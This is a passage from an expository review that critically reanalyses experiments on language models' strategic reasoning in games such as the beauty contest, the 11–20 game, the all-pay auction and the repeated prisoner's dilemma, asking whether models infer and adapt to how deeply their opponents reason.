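In the other half of Zhang and Sarkar's experiment, the prompt did not mention levels at all. The model could call a tool that returned 30 choices its opponent had made against other players. Zhang and Sarkar generated these from a level with a logit rule like the one that Jia and colleagues fitted. An opponent at level k expects to face the level k−1 choice, and the probability that she makes choice s is proportional to

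exp(λ (u(s) − u_min) / (u_max − u_min)),

where u(s) is the payoff of s against the choice she expects, and u_min and u_max are the lowest and highest payoffs she could get. The parameter λ sets how closely her moves follow her payoffs. Zhang and Sarkar used λ = 1, 3 and 10. Level-0 opponents chose entirely at random.

A level-5 opponent in the all-pay auction with λ = 10 expects a bid of 4. Bidding 5 would earn her 7, bidding 6 would earn 6, bidding 7 would earn 5, and the worst bid, 3, would lose 3. On a scale from 0 for the worst payoff to 1 for the best, bids of 5, 6 and 7 score 1, 0.9 and 0.8. Each drop of 0.1 divides a bid's probability by about 2.7. She bids 5 with 63% probability, 6 with 23%, 7 with 9% and 8 with 3%, so the bids shown to the model will include about nineteen 5s, seven 6s, two or three 7s and perhaps an 8.

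Zhang and Sarkar count a bid of 6 as correct because it is the best reply to a bid of 5. But this opponent bids 6 or more over a third of the time. Against her mix of bids, a bid of 6 earns 3.0 on average, a bid of 7 earns 3.9 and a bid of 8 earns 3.6. The best bid is therefore 7, which Zhang and Sarkar count as an error of one step.

The Nash demand game has the same problem in a stronger form. A level-5 opponent most often demands 15, and the answer counted as correct is 14. But with λ = 10, the opponent demands 15 only 49% of the time and usually demands less the rest of the time. A player who demands 14 gets nothing when the opponent demands between 7 and 14, and earns 5.5 on average. The best reply is 12, which earns 8.4 and is two steps away from 14.

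One can repeat this calculation for every level. The table compares the four models' results at λ = 10 with those of an ideal player who always chooses the best reply to the opponent's true probabilities.

| Game | Models, exact | Models, within one step | Ideal player, exact | Ideal player, within one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modified 11–20 | 80.5–90.5% | 81–90.5% | 80% | 90% |
| Ring 11–20 | 55–66% | 56–71% | 44% | 44% |
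| All-pay auction | 10–18% | 77.5–89.5% | 10% | 90% |
| Nash demand | 0.5–2.5% | 0.5–6% | 0% | 0% |

Zhang and Sarkar conclude that inferring an opponent's depth from past play "degrades accuracy sharply and unevenly across games". But the ideal player's score falls by similar amounts in the same games, so even a score below 3% in the Nash demand game is not evidence that the models failed to infer anything. It seems more likely that they mostly replied well to the moves they saw and were marked down for it. Matching totals do not prove that the models made the same choices as the ideal player, however, and 30 moves will sometimes favour a slightly different reply.

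At the two ends of the scale, some answers scored as errors also earn more than the answers scored as correct. Against a level-9 opponent in the modified 11–20 game, the models requested 70 in 64 of 80 trials, while the answer scored as correct is 50. Zhang and Sarkar describe this as falling back to the level-0 choice, although the models had identified the opponent's choice almost exactly. But this opponent requests the expected 52 only 76% of the time, so a request of 50 earns about 68 on average, while a request of 70 earns 70 for certain. Against random level-0 opponents, the models went several steps too far. In the all-pay auction, at least, high bids are right against such an opponent, since each extra unit costs 1 and raises the expected winnings by 12/11. The best bid is 10, while the answer scored as correct is 1.

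In the ring game, the models matched the scored answer more often than the ideal player does. In some trials, they evidently replied to the opponent's most common move when a safe 20 would have earned slightly more. This is a small mistake in weighing risks, and its direction is the opposite of the one the accuracy figures suggest.

At lower values of λ, the history contains too little information, so low accuracy in these trials is weak evidence about the models' ability. With λ = 1, for example, the level-5 bidder bids 5 about 14% of the time and 6 about 13%, and nobody could reliably tell from 30 bids which is more common.

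None of this shows that the models can work out how many steps an opponent takes. In these trials a model doesn't need to know that its opponent takes five steps, because it can count how often each number occurs and choose the one that scores best against those frequencies. To find out whether a model has recognised the opponent's way of reasoning, researchers would have to show it moves from one game and ask it to predict the same opponent in another, where it can't use the old frequencies.

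### Thinking about what the opponent expects

Some chains of thought went beyond the frequencies and described the opponent as reasoning about the model's own choice, which Zhang and Sarkar call mentalizing. They had Claude Opus 4.8 look for mentalizing statements in the trials with past moves, and compared accuracy in trials with and without such statements. The last column combines their figures into an overall accuracy.

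| Model | Trials with mentalizing | Accuracy with | Accuracy without | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.0% | 40.3% | 19.3% | 20.6% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 28.3% | 29.6% | 12.4% | 17.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 39.3% | 20.6% | 15.7% | 17.6% |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 65.7% | 21.4% | 10.4% | 17.6% |

Within each model, accuracy is higher in trials with mentalizing, and about twice as high for all but Gemma. Across models, those that mentalize more do not consistently perform better, although Zhang and Sarkar write that they do. Sonnet mentalizes least and has the highest overall accuracy. At λ = 10 alone, Gemma has the highest accuracy, about 42%, and DeepSeek, which mentalizes most, has the lowest, about 38%. Such small differences between models are weak evidence either way, because the results of repeated trials depend so much on the game and the level.

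Even the pattern within each model may not show that mentalizing helps. The figures combine four games and three values of λ, and accuracy across these ranges from over 80% to almost zero. If a clear history with one dominant number prompts a model to explain that number by what the opponent expects, mentalizing will be most common in the trials that are easiest anyway. A fair comparison would match trials by game, level and λ. It would also score replies by their payoffs, since the most accurate model is not the one that plays best in the all-pay auction and the Nash demand game.

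### Knowing an opponent's habits and acting on them

In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) measured how much three open-weight models, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B, earned in repeated two-action games against an opponent who chose each action with a fixed probability. The model saw the payoffs and all past moves, and had to answer with a single letter. The researchers also trained a probe, a linear formula that estimates the opponent's probabilities from the model's internal activity just before it answers.

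In about 95% of games, a player who best-responded to the probe's estimate would have earned more than the model did. Llama's own choices covered only 34% of the distance between random and optimal play, and best-responding to the probe's estimate would have covered almost all of the rest. The estimates the models stated in words were usually less accurate than the probe's, but the models would have done better by acting on those too.

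The models had trouble choosing a reply in these games, partly because of how the actions were labeled. They often gave the best reply a probability above 90% when it was called A, but much less when it was called B. In about half of all games with randomly drawn payoffs, one action is better whatever the opponent does, so a wrong prediction can't explain failures there. The opponent's probabilities are also easy to recover, since a linear formula applied directly to the information in the prompt estimated them almost as well as the probe did. In effect, the models did worse than a player who counts the opponent's moves and compares two expected payoffs.

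This looks like the opposite of Zhang and Sarkar's results, where models responded well to what they expected. The most obvious difference is that Zhang and Sarkar's models could reason at length before choosing, while the models here had to answer at once. Newer models may also be better at this. Sobotka and colleagues found that the gap largely closed for GPT-5.4 mini in games with two actions but reopened in games with three.

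The experiments also made the opponent harder to work out. In the easiest version, the opponent had one of two known strategies, and the model only had to compare them with the past moves. For the larger models, the probe identified the right type in over 75% of games. When the opponent used different strategies in two kinds of round, accuracy fell below 65%. In the hardest version, the two possible opponents had different goals, and the model had to work out how each would play in equilibrium before comparing. Accuracy was no better there, and sometimes close to chance. This task is closer than counting moves to inferring how someone reasons, and the models were poor at it, at least without a chain of thought.

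But the larger models chose the best reply more often in the hardest version than in the easiest. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that the models reacted directly to the past moves, without forming a view of who the opponent was. That works just as well against an opponent whose habits never change.

It is easier to see whether the opponent's depth matters in its own right in games where two players have to coordinate. In *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* (Mu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), two agents repeatedly choose A or B and each earn 5 points when their choices differ. Suppose a level-0 agent would choose A. A level-1 agent expects this and chooses B. A level-2 agent expects B and chooses A, the same choice as the level-0 agent. Two agents at the same level also make the same choice. Pairs one level apart scored the maximum of 75 points, while all other pairs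 averaged between 0 and 22. An agent two levels deeper than its partner did about as badly as one at the same level.

Mu and colleagues have the language model carry out the reasoning steps, but use an ordinary program to decide how many steps to take. The program keeps three imaginary partners, at levels 0, 1 and 2, and has the model predict what each would do. It compares these predictions with the real partner's moves, then relies mostly or entirely on the imaginary partner with the fewest errors. They report that agents with this addition coordinated well with different kinds of partner. Unlike a count of past moves, this method can predict what a partner will do in a new position, which the agents needed when they had to pass each other on a grid.

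### When the chain of replies has no end

Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli also studied what models do when nobody tells them the opponent's level. In the beauty contest, the models still listed one step after another, and the next section covers where they stopped. In the 11–20 game, the chain of steps returns from 11 to 20, so it never leads to an answer. Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli found no sign that models followed this loop. Some turned to the equilibrium instead, and others picked a number that stood out, such as the lowest or highest allowed.

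Models that mentioned the Nash equilibrium did not always play it. Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli searched 500 chains of thought per model for the word "Nash" and checked whether the final request was between 15 and 20, the range used in equilibrium. When the word appeared, the request was in this range in 332 of 345 cases (96%) for DeepSeek-R1, 258 of 303 (85%) for o3-mini, 103 of 466 (22%) for DeepSeek-V3, and 28 of 177 (16%) for Claude 3.7 without thinking. A random choice from 11 to 20 would fall in the range 60% of the time, so R1's result is only moderately impressive, and V3 and Claude did worse than chance.

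Even models that worked out the equilibrium kept requesting the same one or two numbers, although the equilibrium requires mixing. Raising the temperature from 0.25 to 0.75 made little difference, which fits Foster's later finding that models need a random-number tool to mix. One of o3-mini's explanations was that all requests from 15 to 20 earn 20 on average, so it might as well request the lowest. That reasoning is sound against an opponent who mixes correctly, but an opponent who has noticed that o3-mini keeps requesting 15 can request 14 and collect 34.

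Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli see these rules of thumb as a response to complexity, and as inventions of the models that differ from known human biases. Both claims go further than the evidence. The 11–20 game has only ten options and needs less arithmetic than their beauty contest, so it hardly seems the more complex of the two. People are also drawn to the ends of a range when they have no better reason to choose. A simpler explanation is that the models had no basis for deciding where to stop reasoning. Many of them could find the right request in the same game when the prompt gave the opponent's level, because a player who knows she is facing a level-2 opponent can reason step by step to 17 and stop there.

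## How choices change with who the opponent is said to be

A player who has never seen her opponents' past moves may still know whether they are students, professionals or computer programs. Researchers change only the description of the opponents to test whether language models use such information to judge how many steps ahead those opponents will reason.

### Students, game theorists and angry players

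In *Strategizing with AI*, Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025) had five models replay 16 beauty contests from earlier experiments with people, 50 times each. The prompt described the opponents by their training, their mood, or their score on the cognitive reflection test, whose questions have a tempting wrong answer. The table covers three groups of opponents, in games with 18 players and p = 2/3. The second row gives two thirds of the human average, which is roughly the best guess against that group.

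| | Nagel's students | First-year economics students | Game theory conference |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's average guess | 36.7 | 29.3 | 19.0 |
| Two thirds of that average | 24.5 | 19.5 | 12.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.2 | 20.6 | 15.3 |
| GPT-4o | 22.0 | 26.1 | 20.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 22.2 | 23.7 | 21.6 |
| Gemini Flash | 14.9 | 23.3 | 7.4 |
| Llama 4 | 2.8 | 15.9 | 0.7 |

Most of the models' averages are below the human ones, and Alekseenko and colleagues conclude that language models tend to expect more sophisticated competitors than people do. But a player who predicts the others perfectly also guesses well below their average, so it is fairer to compare the models' guesses with the second row. Against Nagel's students, every model guessed too low. If each guess was a best reply to what the model expected, the two GPT models overestimated the students' depth by about a quarter of a step,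 Claude and Gemini by about one step, and Llama by more than five. Against the first-year students, four of the five models guessed too high, so by the same measure they underestimated these students' depth. Only Llama overestimated all three groups.

The models adjusted in the right direction, but by different amounts. Each guessed lower against conference audiences than against first-year students, lower against people with high test scores than against people with low ones, and lower against people in a neutral mood than against angry people. The best guess is about 7 points lower against game theorists than against first-year students. Claude and GPT-4o lowered their guesses by 5 to 6 points, GPT-4o mini by 2, and Gemini and Llama by 15 to 16.

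The models seem to have reacted to the words in the descriptions more than to any knowledge of how each group plays. All five guessed higher against the first-year economists than against Nagel's students, although the economists had guessed lower. In at least one contest, the prompt added that the first-year students had no formal training in game theory, which may have made them sound more naive than they were. In a three-player contest against people who were neither angry nor sad, Gemini and Llama guessed almost exactly 0, as if those people were perfectly rational. Gemini guessed 13.7 against sad people, although sadness had not clearly changed how people played in the original experiment.

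Rewording the game could affect guesses more than changing the opponents. When Alekseenko and colleagues described it as a game show in which contestants put stones into a pot, GPT-4o's average guess against game theorists fell from 20.5 to 7.6.

The prompt also told the model that it had the same skills, knowledge and intelligence as its opponents, so a high guess against people with low test scores could be a prediction about them or the model playing the part of such a person. To check this, the researchers explicitly told the models that they had a low score themselves. All five models then guessed higher at both values of p, close to the level-1 answers of 33.3 and 25. The researchers regard the effect as small, but some of the adjustment to weak opponents may be role-playing.

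Two of the contests had only two players, which makes 0 the dominant choice whoever the opponent is. The models still adjusted to their opponents, which was a mistake here. Gemini, for example, averaged 22.6 against students and 5.5 against a conference audience. Alekseenko and colleagues had GPT-4o classify the 500 explanations from these contests, and it found none pointing out that 0 can never do worse than another number. They cite an experiment with similar games by Rydval and colleagues (2009), in which about a third of people recognized this. Llama averaged 0.9 against the conference audience but 18.7 against students, so it presumably chose 0 against the audience because it expected experts to choose 0.

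The same contests, run with Llama models of five sizes, give the best evidence that stronger models adapt better. The table shows average guesses at p = 2/3.

| Parameters | First-year students | Game theorists | Low test score | High test score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 49.8 | 63.6 | 47.4 | 49.5 |
| 3 billion | 43.3 | 44.5 | 35.8 | 39.4 |
| 8 billion | 43.4 | 55.9 | 43.3 | 44.0 |
| 70 billion | 35.5 | 33.1 | 35.0 | 30.3 |
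| 405 billion | 29.4 | 11.6 | 32.1 | 9.7 |

The three smaller models guessed higher against the more sophisticated group in both comparisons, while the two larger ones guessed lower. The largest model's low guesses against strong opponents look more like adaptation than the approach to equilibrium that Alekseenko and colleagues see in the larger models, because it still guessed around 30 against weak opponents. Similarly, according to Fehr and Huck (2016), human players below a certain level of cognitive ability do not adapt to their opponents at all.

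### Stopping early on purpose

Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli also ran their beauty contest, with p = 0.9 and guesses in the thousands, without telling the models how far to reason. The prompt described the ten other players only as human decision makers. The models had to write out each step before answering, and each model played 100 times.

| Model | Most common level | τ | Steps written out |
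|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 3 | 3.6 | 3.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking | 3 | 3.7 | 4.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| o3-mini | 9 | 7.1 | 3.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4 | 5.0 | 5.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 4 | 4.4 | 4.3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 4 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 1 | 3.4 | 4.8 |

Most of these models stopped at level 3 or 4, although many could reply correctly to much deeper opponents when the prompt gave the level. Some worked out further steps and then went back, as Claude with thinking did in 37% of its runs and o3 in 21%. In one run, Claude calculated 3,285 and returned to 3,650, explaining that most people reason only one or two levels. Sobotka and colleagues warn that such explanations can misrepresent what a model expects, but in these runs the written numbers also show the model going past its final answer and returning to it.

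The reasoning models played at a shallower depth than their standard counterparts. Claude's τ was 3.7 with thinking and 5.0 without, and R1's was 3.3 against V3's 4.4. The stronger o3 also had a much lower τ than o3-mini. These results make sense if a stronger model is better at predicting people as well as at calculating. Suppose the ten other players all stop after one step and guess 4,505. A player who goes three steps, to 3,649, is closest to the target and wins. A player who goes five steps, to 2,956, overshoots so far that she loses to the people who took one step, even though a ranking by depth would put her first. Without human results for the same version of the game, it is unclear whether three steps is the best depth against real people.

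o3-mini wrote out only about three steps, so its result does not mean that it reasoned through nine. It probably jumped to a low number, perhaps using the fact that the equilibrium is at the bottom of the range.

*CHBench* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2025) paired six models with one another in 15 matrix games of 30 rounds each and estimated each model's average level against each opponent. In the level-k fit, the averages ranged from 0.66 to 1.13, and a model's level typically varied by at most about 0.1 between opponents. Liu and colleagues take this stability as evidence that the benchmark is robust, but the basic prompt referred only to "your opponent" and left out all earlier moves, so the models had no information about their opponents to adapt to.

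When the prompt included the earlier moves, all six models reached a higher average level. In the level-k fit, the variation between opponents also grew for five of the six, to about 0.27 levels for DeepSeek-V3, but in the cognitive hierarchy fit it grew for three and shrank for the other three. CHBench therefore doesn't establish whether models adjust their depth to an opponent once they have seen it play. Discussing the game with an advisor, played by the same kind of model, lowered the average level for five models. Liu and colleagues suspect that the models accepted cooperative suggestions too readily.

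### Humans, AIs and "AI models like you"

In a second experiment, Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli used the standard beauty contest with p = 2/3 and told the models that the other players thought like humans, language models, experts or "yourself". The baseline prompt only called them opponents. The table gives the most common level of reasoning, and "eq." means a jump to the equilibrium.

| Model | Baseline | Human | Language model | Expert | Yourself |
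|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 2 | 2 | eq. | eq. | eq. |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking | 3 | 2 | 4 | eq. | eq. |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | eq. | eq. |
| o3-mini | eq. | 2 | eq. | eq. | eq. |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | eq. |
| DeepSeek-V3 | eq. | 4 | eq. | eq. | eq. |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 | 3 | eq. | eq. | eq. |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | eq. | 2 | eq. | 5 | eq. |

Every model reasoned more deeply against language models than against humans. The word "human" alone was enough to move o3-mini, V3 and Mistral from the equilibrium to a level between 2 and 4. Claude and R1 expected language models to reason only a little further than people. The reason given in some chains of thought was that language models learn from human data and so probably play about one level above humans.

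When the opponents were described as "yourself", all eight models chose the equilibrium of 0, even Mistral, one of the smallest. A player whose opponents think exactly as she does can't be one level above them. If she picks a positive number, they pick it too, and each of them would do better by going lower, so only 0 is stable. She can work this out without knowing anything about how she plays.

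Kim made a similar comparison with 28 models and drew a much bolder conclusion. The three prompts differed only in whether they called the opponents "humans", "other AI models" or "AI models like you". The table gives average guesses for some of the models.

| Model | Humans | Other AI models | AI models like you |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 45.2 | 46.8 | 45.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 23.1 | 21.9 | 22.3 |
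| Claude 3 Opus | 19.0 | 13.5 | 9.6 |
| GPT-4o | 20.7 | 12.6 | 11.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20.3 | 7.4 | 6.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20.8 | 5.1 | 0.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20.2 | 1.8 | 0.7 |
| GPT-5 | 21.3 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| o1 | 20.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Kim counts 21 of the 28 models as self-aware because they guessed clearly lower against AIs than against humans, and no higher against AIs like themselves than against other AIs. The median guesses of these 21 models were on average 15.6 points lower against AIs than against humans, and another 1.15 points lower when the AIs were "like you". Kim concludes that such models rank themselves as the most rational players, then other AIs, then humans.

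### Self-knowledge, beliefs about AIs, or wording

Kim's selection of models partly produces the ranking of self above other AIs, because a model could not count as self-aware if its median guess was higher against similar models than against AIs. Gemini 2.0 Flash, for example, dropped from 16 against humans to 10 against AIs, but Kim excluded it because its median against similar models was 10.5. Across all 28 models, the average drop from AIs to similar models is only 0.45 points, mostly because Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite rose from 3 to 15. The words "like you" probably still have a small effect, since 23 of the 28 models had a lower average guess with them than without.

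A model that knows itself should be able to predict its own play, and Kim's data allow a rough test of this. Claude Sonnet 4.5's median guess against models like itself was 7.5, which is the best reply to an average of about 11, but its own guesses in this condition averaged only 6. Any model that keeps guessing above 0 has the same problem, because it would guess lower if it correctly predicted its copies' guesses. The models that guessed 0 did predict their copies correctly, but any player who assumes that all AIs play the equilibrium would make the same prediction, even if that player is not an AI.

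A general belief that AIs are highly rational explains the large first drop better, and people seem to share it. Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025), in *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, had the same people play a beauty contest for money against other people and against language models. They chose significantly lower numbers against the language models, mainly because more of them chose 0. These people were not recognising themselves in their opponents, so a language model that guesses lower against AIs need not be recognising itself either. It may have learned the belief from its training text, although Kim's experiment can't show where the belief comes from.

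The belief was also partly wrong for the models Kim tested. Choosing 0 is right only if nearly all the other AIs choose it too. If all 28 models had entered one contest, each knowing only that the others were AI models, the average guess would have been 8.6 and the target about 5.8. GPT-5 and o1 would have guessed too low, and the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet's typical guess of 5 would have been much closer.

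The small second drop may depend on whether a model takes "like you" to mean that its opponents are equally capable, that they are copies of it, or that they will reason in the same way. In *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, Cuhel, Za and Panos separated the effect of identity from that of similar behaviour in games with seven frontier models. The models cooperated as much with a stranger whose choices were correlated with their own as with a correlated copy of themselves. If this carries over to the beauty contest, "like you" lowers guesses because the model expects its opponents to reason as it does, and the model's view of itself has no separate effect.

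The word "advanced" could also have influenced both drops. The prompts that Kim prints mention "AI models", but the results section refers to "advanced AI models". If the prompts the models received included "advanced", some may have moved to 0 because of it, much as Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli's models did when their prompt included "expert". Kim acknowledges that the results may depend on the wording and that other versions of the prompt still need testing.

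In Barak and Costa-Gomes's experiment, the shift toward 0 came mostly from people with high strategic reasoning ability. Those who chose 0 explained that language models reason well and, more surprisingly, tend to cooperate. Whether 0 is a good choice depends on what the language models are told about their opponents. Suppose one person plays against ten copies of GPT-5, each of which is told that its opponents are human and guesses about 21. If she expects the models to be perfectly rational and chooses 0, the target is about 13 and she loses to all ten, whereas a guess of 14 would have won.

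## Repeated games: learning, prediction and the last round

A player who meets the same opponents more than once can observe what they do instead of relying on a description of them. Repetition also lets players reward and punish one another, so a choice that hurts a player now may benefit them later. If everyone knows when the game will end, a player can also use backward induction, solving the game from the last round to the first.

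In each round of a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, both players get 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Nobody can punish a defection in round 10, so both players defect there. Cooperating in round 9 can't change that, so they defect in round 9 as well, and the same argument applies to every earlier round. In equilibrium, both players defect ten times and earn 10 points each, although they would have earned 30 each by cooperating throughout.

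One can also count this reasoning in levels. Suppose a level-0 player cooperates until the other player defects, then defects for the rest of the game. A level-1 player's best reply is to cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the tenth, which earns 32 points. A level-2 player's best reply to level 1 is to defect from round 9, which earns 30 points instead of 28. Each further level defects one round earlier, so level 10 is the first level to defect from the start. A player who considers only the current round also defects from the start, because defecting always earns more points in that round. Early defection can therefore come from very deep reasoning or from hardly any.

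### Learning in the beauty contest

Kader and Lee had groups of eleven copies of the same model play the beauty contest for ten rounds. After each round, every copy learned the average, the target and whether it had won, and its next prompt contained the whole history. At p = 2/3, o1 started lowest, at about level 2, while the other models started at about level 0 or 1. All the models then lowered their guesses, and by round 10 every model except Gemini 1.5 Flash was close to 0. The reasoning models generally approached 0 sooner than the standard ones, and o1 was the fastest. At p = 4/3, where the equilibrium is 100, the models mostly started near 50 and rose, and again only Gemini 1.5 Flash failed to reach the equilibrium.

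Kader and Lee conclude that models can learn to reason at higher levels if they get enough feedback. But the feedback includes the target, so a model can approach the equilibrium by giving the last target as its next guess. The table shows the results if every player follows this rule and if every player instead goes two steps below the last average.

| Round | Repeating the target, p = 2/3 | Two steps below the last average, p = 2/3 | Repeating the target, p = 4/3 |
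|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 50 |
| 2 | 22.2 | 14.8 | 66.7 |
| 3 | 14.8 | 6.6 | 88.9 |
| 4 | 9.9 | 2.9 | 100 |
| 7 | 2.9 | 0.3 | 100 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.02 | 100 |

If every player just guesses the previous round's target, the group gets within one point of 0 in ten rounds, so getting that close doesn't show deeper reasoning. Gemini 1.5 Flash did worse than this rule. After nine chances to revise its guess, it was at about the third step down from 50, which a group starting at 50 and following the rule would reach in three rounds.

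The speed of convergence is more informative than the end point, but part of o1's lead comes from starting lower. If two groups both guess the previous round's target each time, one that starts at 22 stays two rounds ahead of one that starts at 50. A model that had learned to reason further would make guesses that fell a growing number of steps below the previous average. Nagel's students didn't do this, since their most common choice stayed about two steps below it.

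*Game-theory behaviour of large language models* (Lu, 2025) analysed repeated contests between nine older models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2. The models played six rounds at p = 2/3 and saw everyone's choices from up to three past rounds. Their first guesses were between level 0 and level 1, below the typical human level, and most models then lowered their guesses toward 0.

Lu also mixed two types of model, one of which reasoned further than the other, and found that both converged faster than in groups of their own type. If players simply repeated the previous round's target, the shallower type would speed up but the deeper type would slow down. Suppose half the players start at 50 and half at 33.3, so that the target is 27.8. Players who started at 50 then lower their guesses by 44% and those who started at 33.3 lower theirs by 17%, whereas both would lower them by 33% in a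 group of their own type. The deeper type's faster convergence therefore suggests that these models responded to their opponents in some other way, though they are too old to provide much evidence about current models.

### Predicting a partner and acting on it

Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025), in *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, had GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 play 144 kinds of two-player game with two actions each, for ten rounds per game. The models, now mostly of historical interest, did well in the prisoner's dilemma and related games, but poorly in games where the players had to coordinate on an option that only one of them preferred.

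In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4 never cooperated again with a partner who defected in the first round and cooperated in every later one. When the prompt said in advance that the partner would behave this way, GPT-4 still defected in every round, which is the best reply. But when the prompt said that the other player sometimes makes mistakes, GPT-4 started cooperating again in round 3. Backward induction can't explain this change, because defecting in the last round gives a higher payoff whether or not the other player makes mistakes. GPT-4 seems to have defected as punishment, and to have stopped because the prompt offered an innocent explanation for the partner's defection.

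The coordination game was Battle of the Sexes, in which two players want to make the same choice but each prefers a different option. People who play it repeatedly tend to take turns. Suppose matching on a player's favourite gives her 10 points and matching on the other option gives her 7. With a partner who alternates, she earns 85 points over ten rounds by following the partner and 50 by always choosing her favourite. GPT-4 kept choosing its favourite. Akata and colleagues then asked it to predict the partner's next move, and it predicted the alternation correctly from round 5, or from round 3 when it only watched the game. When it had to make a prediction before each choice, it began to alternate in round 6.

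GPT-4 could thus predict what its partner would do but used the prediction only when the prompt made it write one down. Sobotka and colleagues found a similar gap between knowledge and choice in newer open-weight models. Both experiments required the models to answer without working anything out first. Akata and colleagues allowed only a single token, so asking for a prediction also gave GPT-4 its first chance to write down an intermediate step. A model that reasons before answering may predict its partner's move without being asked.

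Research on newer models doesn't settle whether it does. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso gives 25 models a coordination score, the share of rounds in which both players made the same choice, and the scores range from 0.62 to 0.85. But the score combines six games, and only two are versions of Battle of the Sexes. Another is matching pennies, where two players who randomise evenly match half the time without coordinating. A model could therefore get a decent score and still be unable to take turns.

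Affonso also measured how often models cooperated after the other player had cooperated or defected, in a set of ten cooperation games.

| Model | After cooperation | After defection |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 84% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 72% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65% | 4.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 51% | 23% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14% | 22% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2% | 1.0% |

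Most of these models clearly respond to the other player's moves, and they rarely cooperate right after a defection. This looks like the unforgiving play that Akata and colleagues saw in GPT-4, but many opponents in these games defected repeatedly, and it makes sense not to cooperate with them. The low cooperation rates don't show what a model would do if an opponent defected once and then went back to cooperating.

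Responding in kind requires little strategic depth. Tit-for-tat, a strategy for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. It does well without predicting anything. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) reports a tournament in which language models did as well as or better than the best of 240 classical strategies, including tit-for-tat. This result shows that the models can play the game well, but it is little evidence of how many steps ahead they reason. The same paper found that models were worse than people at adapting when the conditions of the game changed, and adapting is harder for a player that follows a fixed rule.

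### Contributions that don't fall

In a public goods game, each player decides how much to put into a shared pot that benefits everyone. Teo's *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* had groups of four play ten rounds. Each player received 20 tokens per round, and every token in the pot paid 0.4 tokens to each of the four. A player therefore lost 0.6 tokens for each token she contributed, while the group as a whole gained 0.6. In equilibrium, nobody contributes anything in any round. People typically start by contributing about half their tokens and give less and less in later rounds.

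Teo used the same six sizes of Qwen 2.5 as in the beauty contest and compared them with 96 people who had played the game in St. Gallen. In one condition, players could pay 1 token after each round to take 3 tokens from another player. The second column of the table averages over many settings, and the model figures in the last two columns come from instruction-tuned models with a neutral prompt.

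| Players | Change in contribution per round | Last-round contribution | Last-round contribution with punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | +0.24 | 9.8 | 9.5 |
| 1.5 billion | +0.13 | 13.0 | 10.8 |
| 3 billion | +0.19 | 11.5 | 9.1 |
| 7 billion | +0.13 | 15.6 | 13.6 |
| 14 billion | +0.16 | 12.5 | 10.3 |
| 32 billion | +0.15 | 8.0 | 7.5 |
| People | −0.91 | 3.0 | 15.2 |

At every size, contributions rose slightly on average instead of falling. Teo concludes that the models recall a level of reasoning that suits the type of game and stick to it, without revising their beliefs from round to round.

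Another of Teo's experiments casts doubt on this conclusion. Teo told the models how much the other three players would contribute on average. For each extra token from the others, the 1.5-billion-parameter model added 0.12 to 0.23 tokens, the 7-billion model 0.25 to 0.34 and the 32-billion model 0.47 to 0.70, depending on temperature. People add 0.5 to 0.7, so at least the largest model adjusts to others about as much as people do.

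Contributions can stay flat even among players who adjust in every round. Suppose each of four players contributes 4 tokens plus 0.6 times what she expects the others to give on average. If all four start at 10, each sees the others gave 10, expects the same again, and contributes 4 + 6 = 10. Human groups usually include some people who give little, and the others reduce their contributions in response. Teo's groups consisted of copies of one model, so the lack of decline may partly reflect how similar the players were. Adding a programmed player that contributes nothing would test whether the models revise their expectations.

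The results with punishment are harder to explain by similarity. When people can punish, their last-round contributions rise from 3.0 to 15.2 tokens, but the models' contributions fell at every size. The models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters punished higher contributors more, which is the opposite of what would keep a group cooperating. Only the 32-billion-parameter model mostly punished those who gave little. Teo treats this pattern as tentative because it varied with model size and prompt wording.

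### Do the models notice the end?

Teo also varied the information in the prompt about when the game would end. One version gave the length as ten rounds, and another gave an 80% chance that the game would continue after each round. The 32-billion-parameter model contributed 1.8 to 3.3 more tokens when the end was uncertain, even though a game with those odds would last only five rounds on average.

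This response makes strategic sense. Suppose all four players contribute everything as long as the others do, and stop for good as soon as someone keeps her tokens. Full contribution earns each player 32 tokens per round. A player who keeps her 20 tokens earns 44 once and 20 in each later round. If the game continues with probability δ, contributing is worth more when

32/(1 − δ) > 44 + 20δ/(1 − δ),

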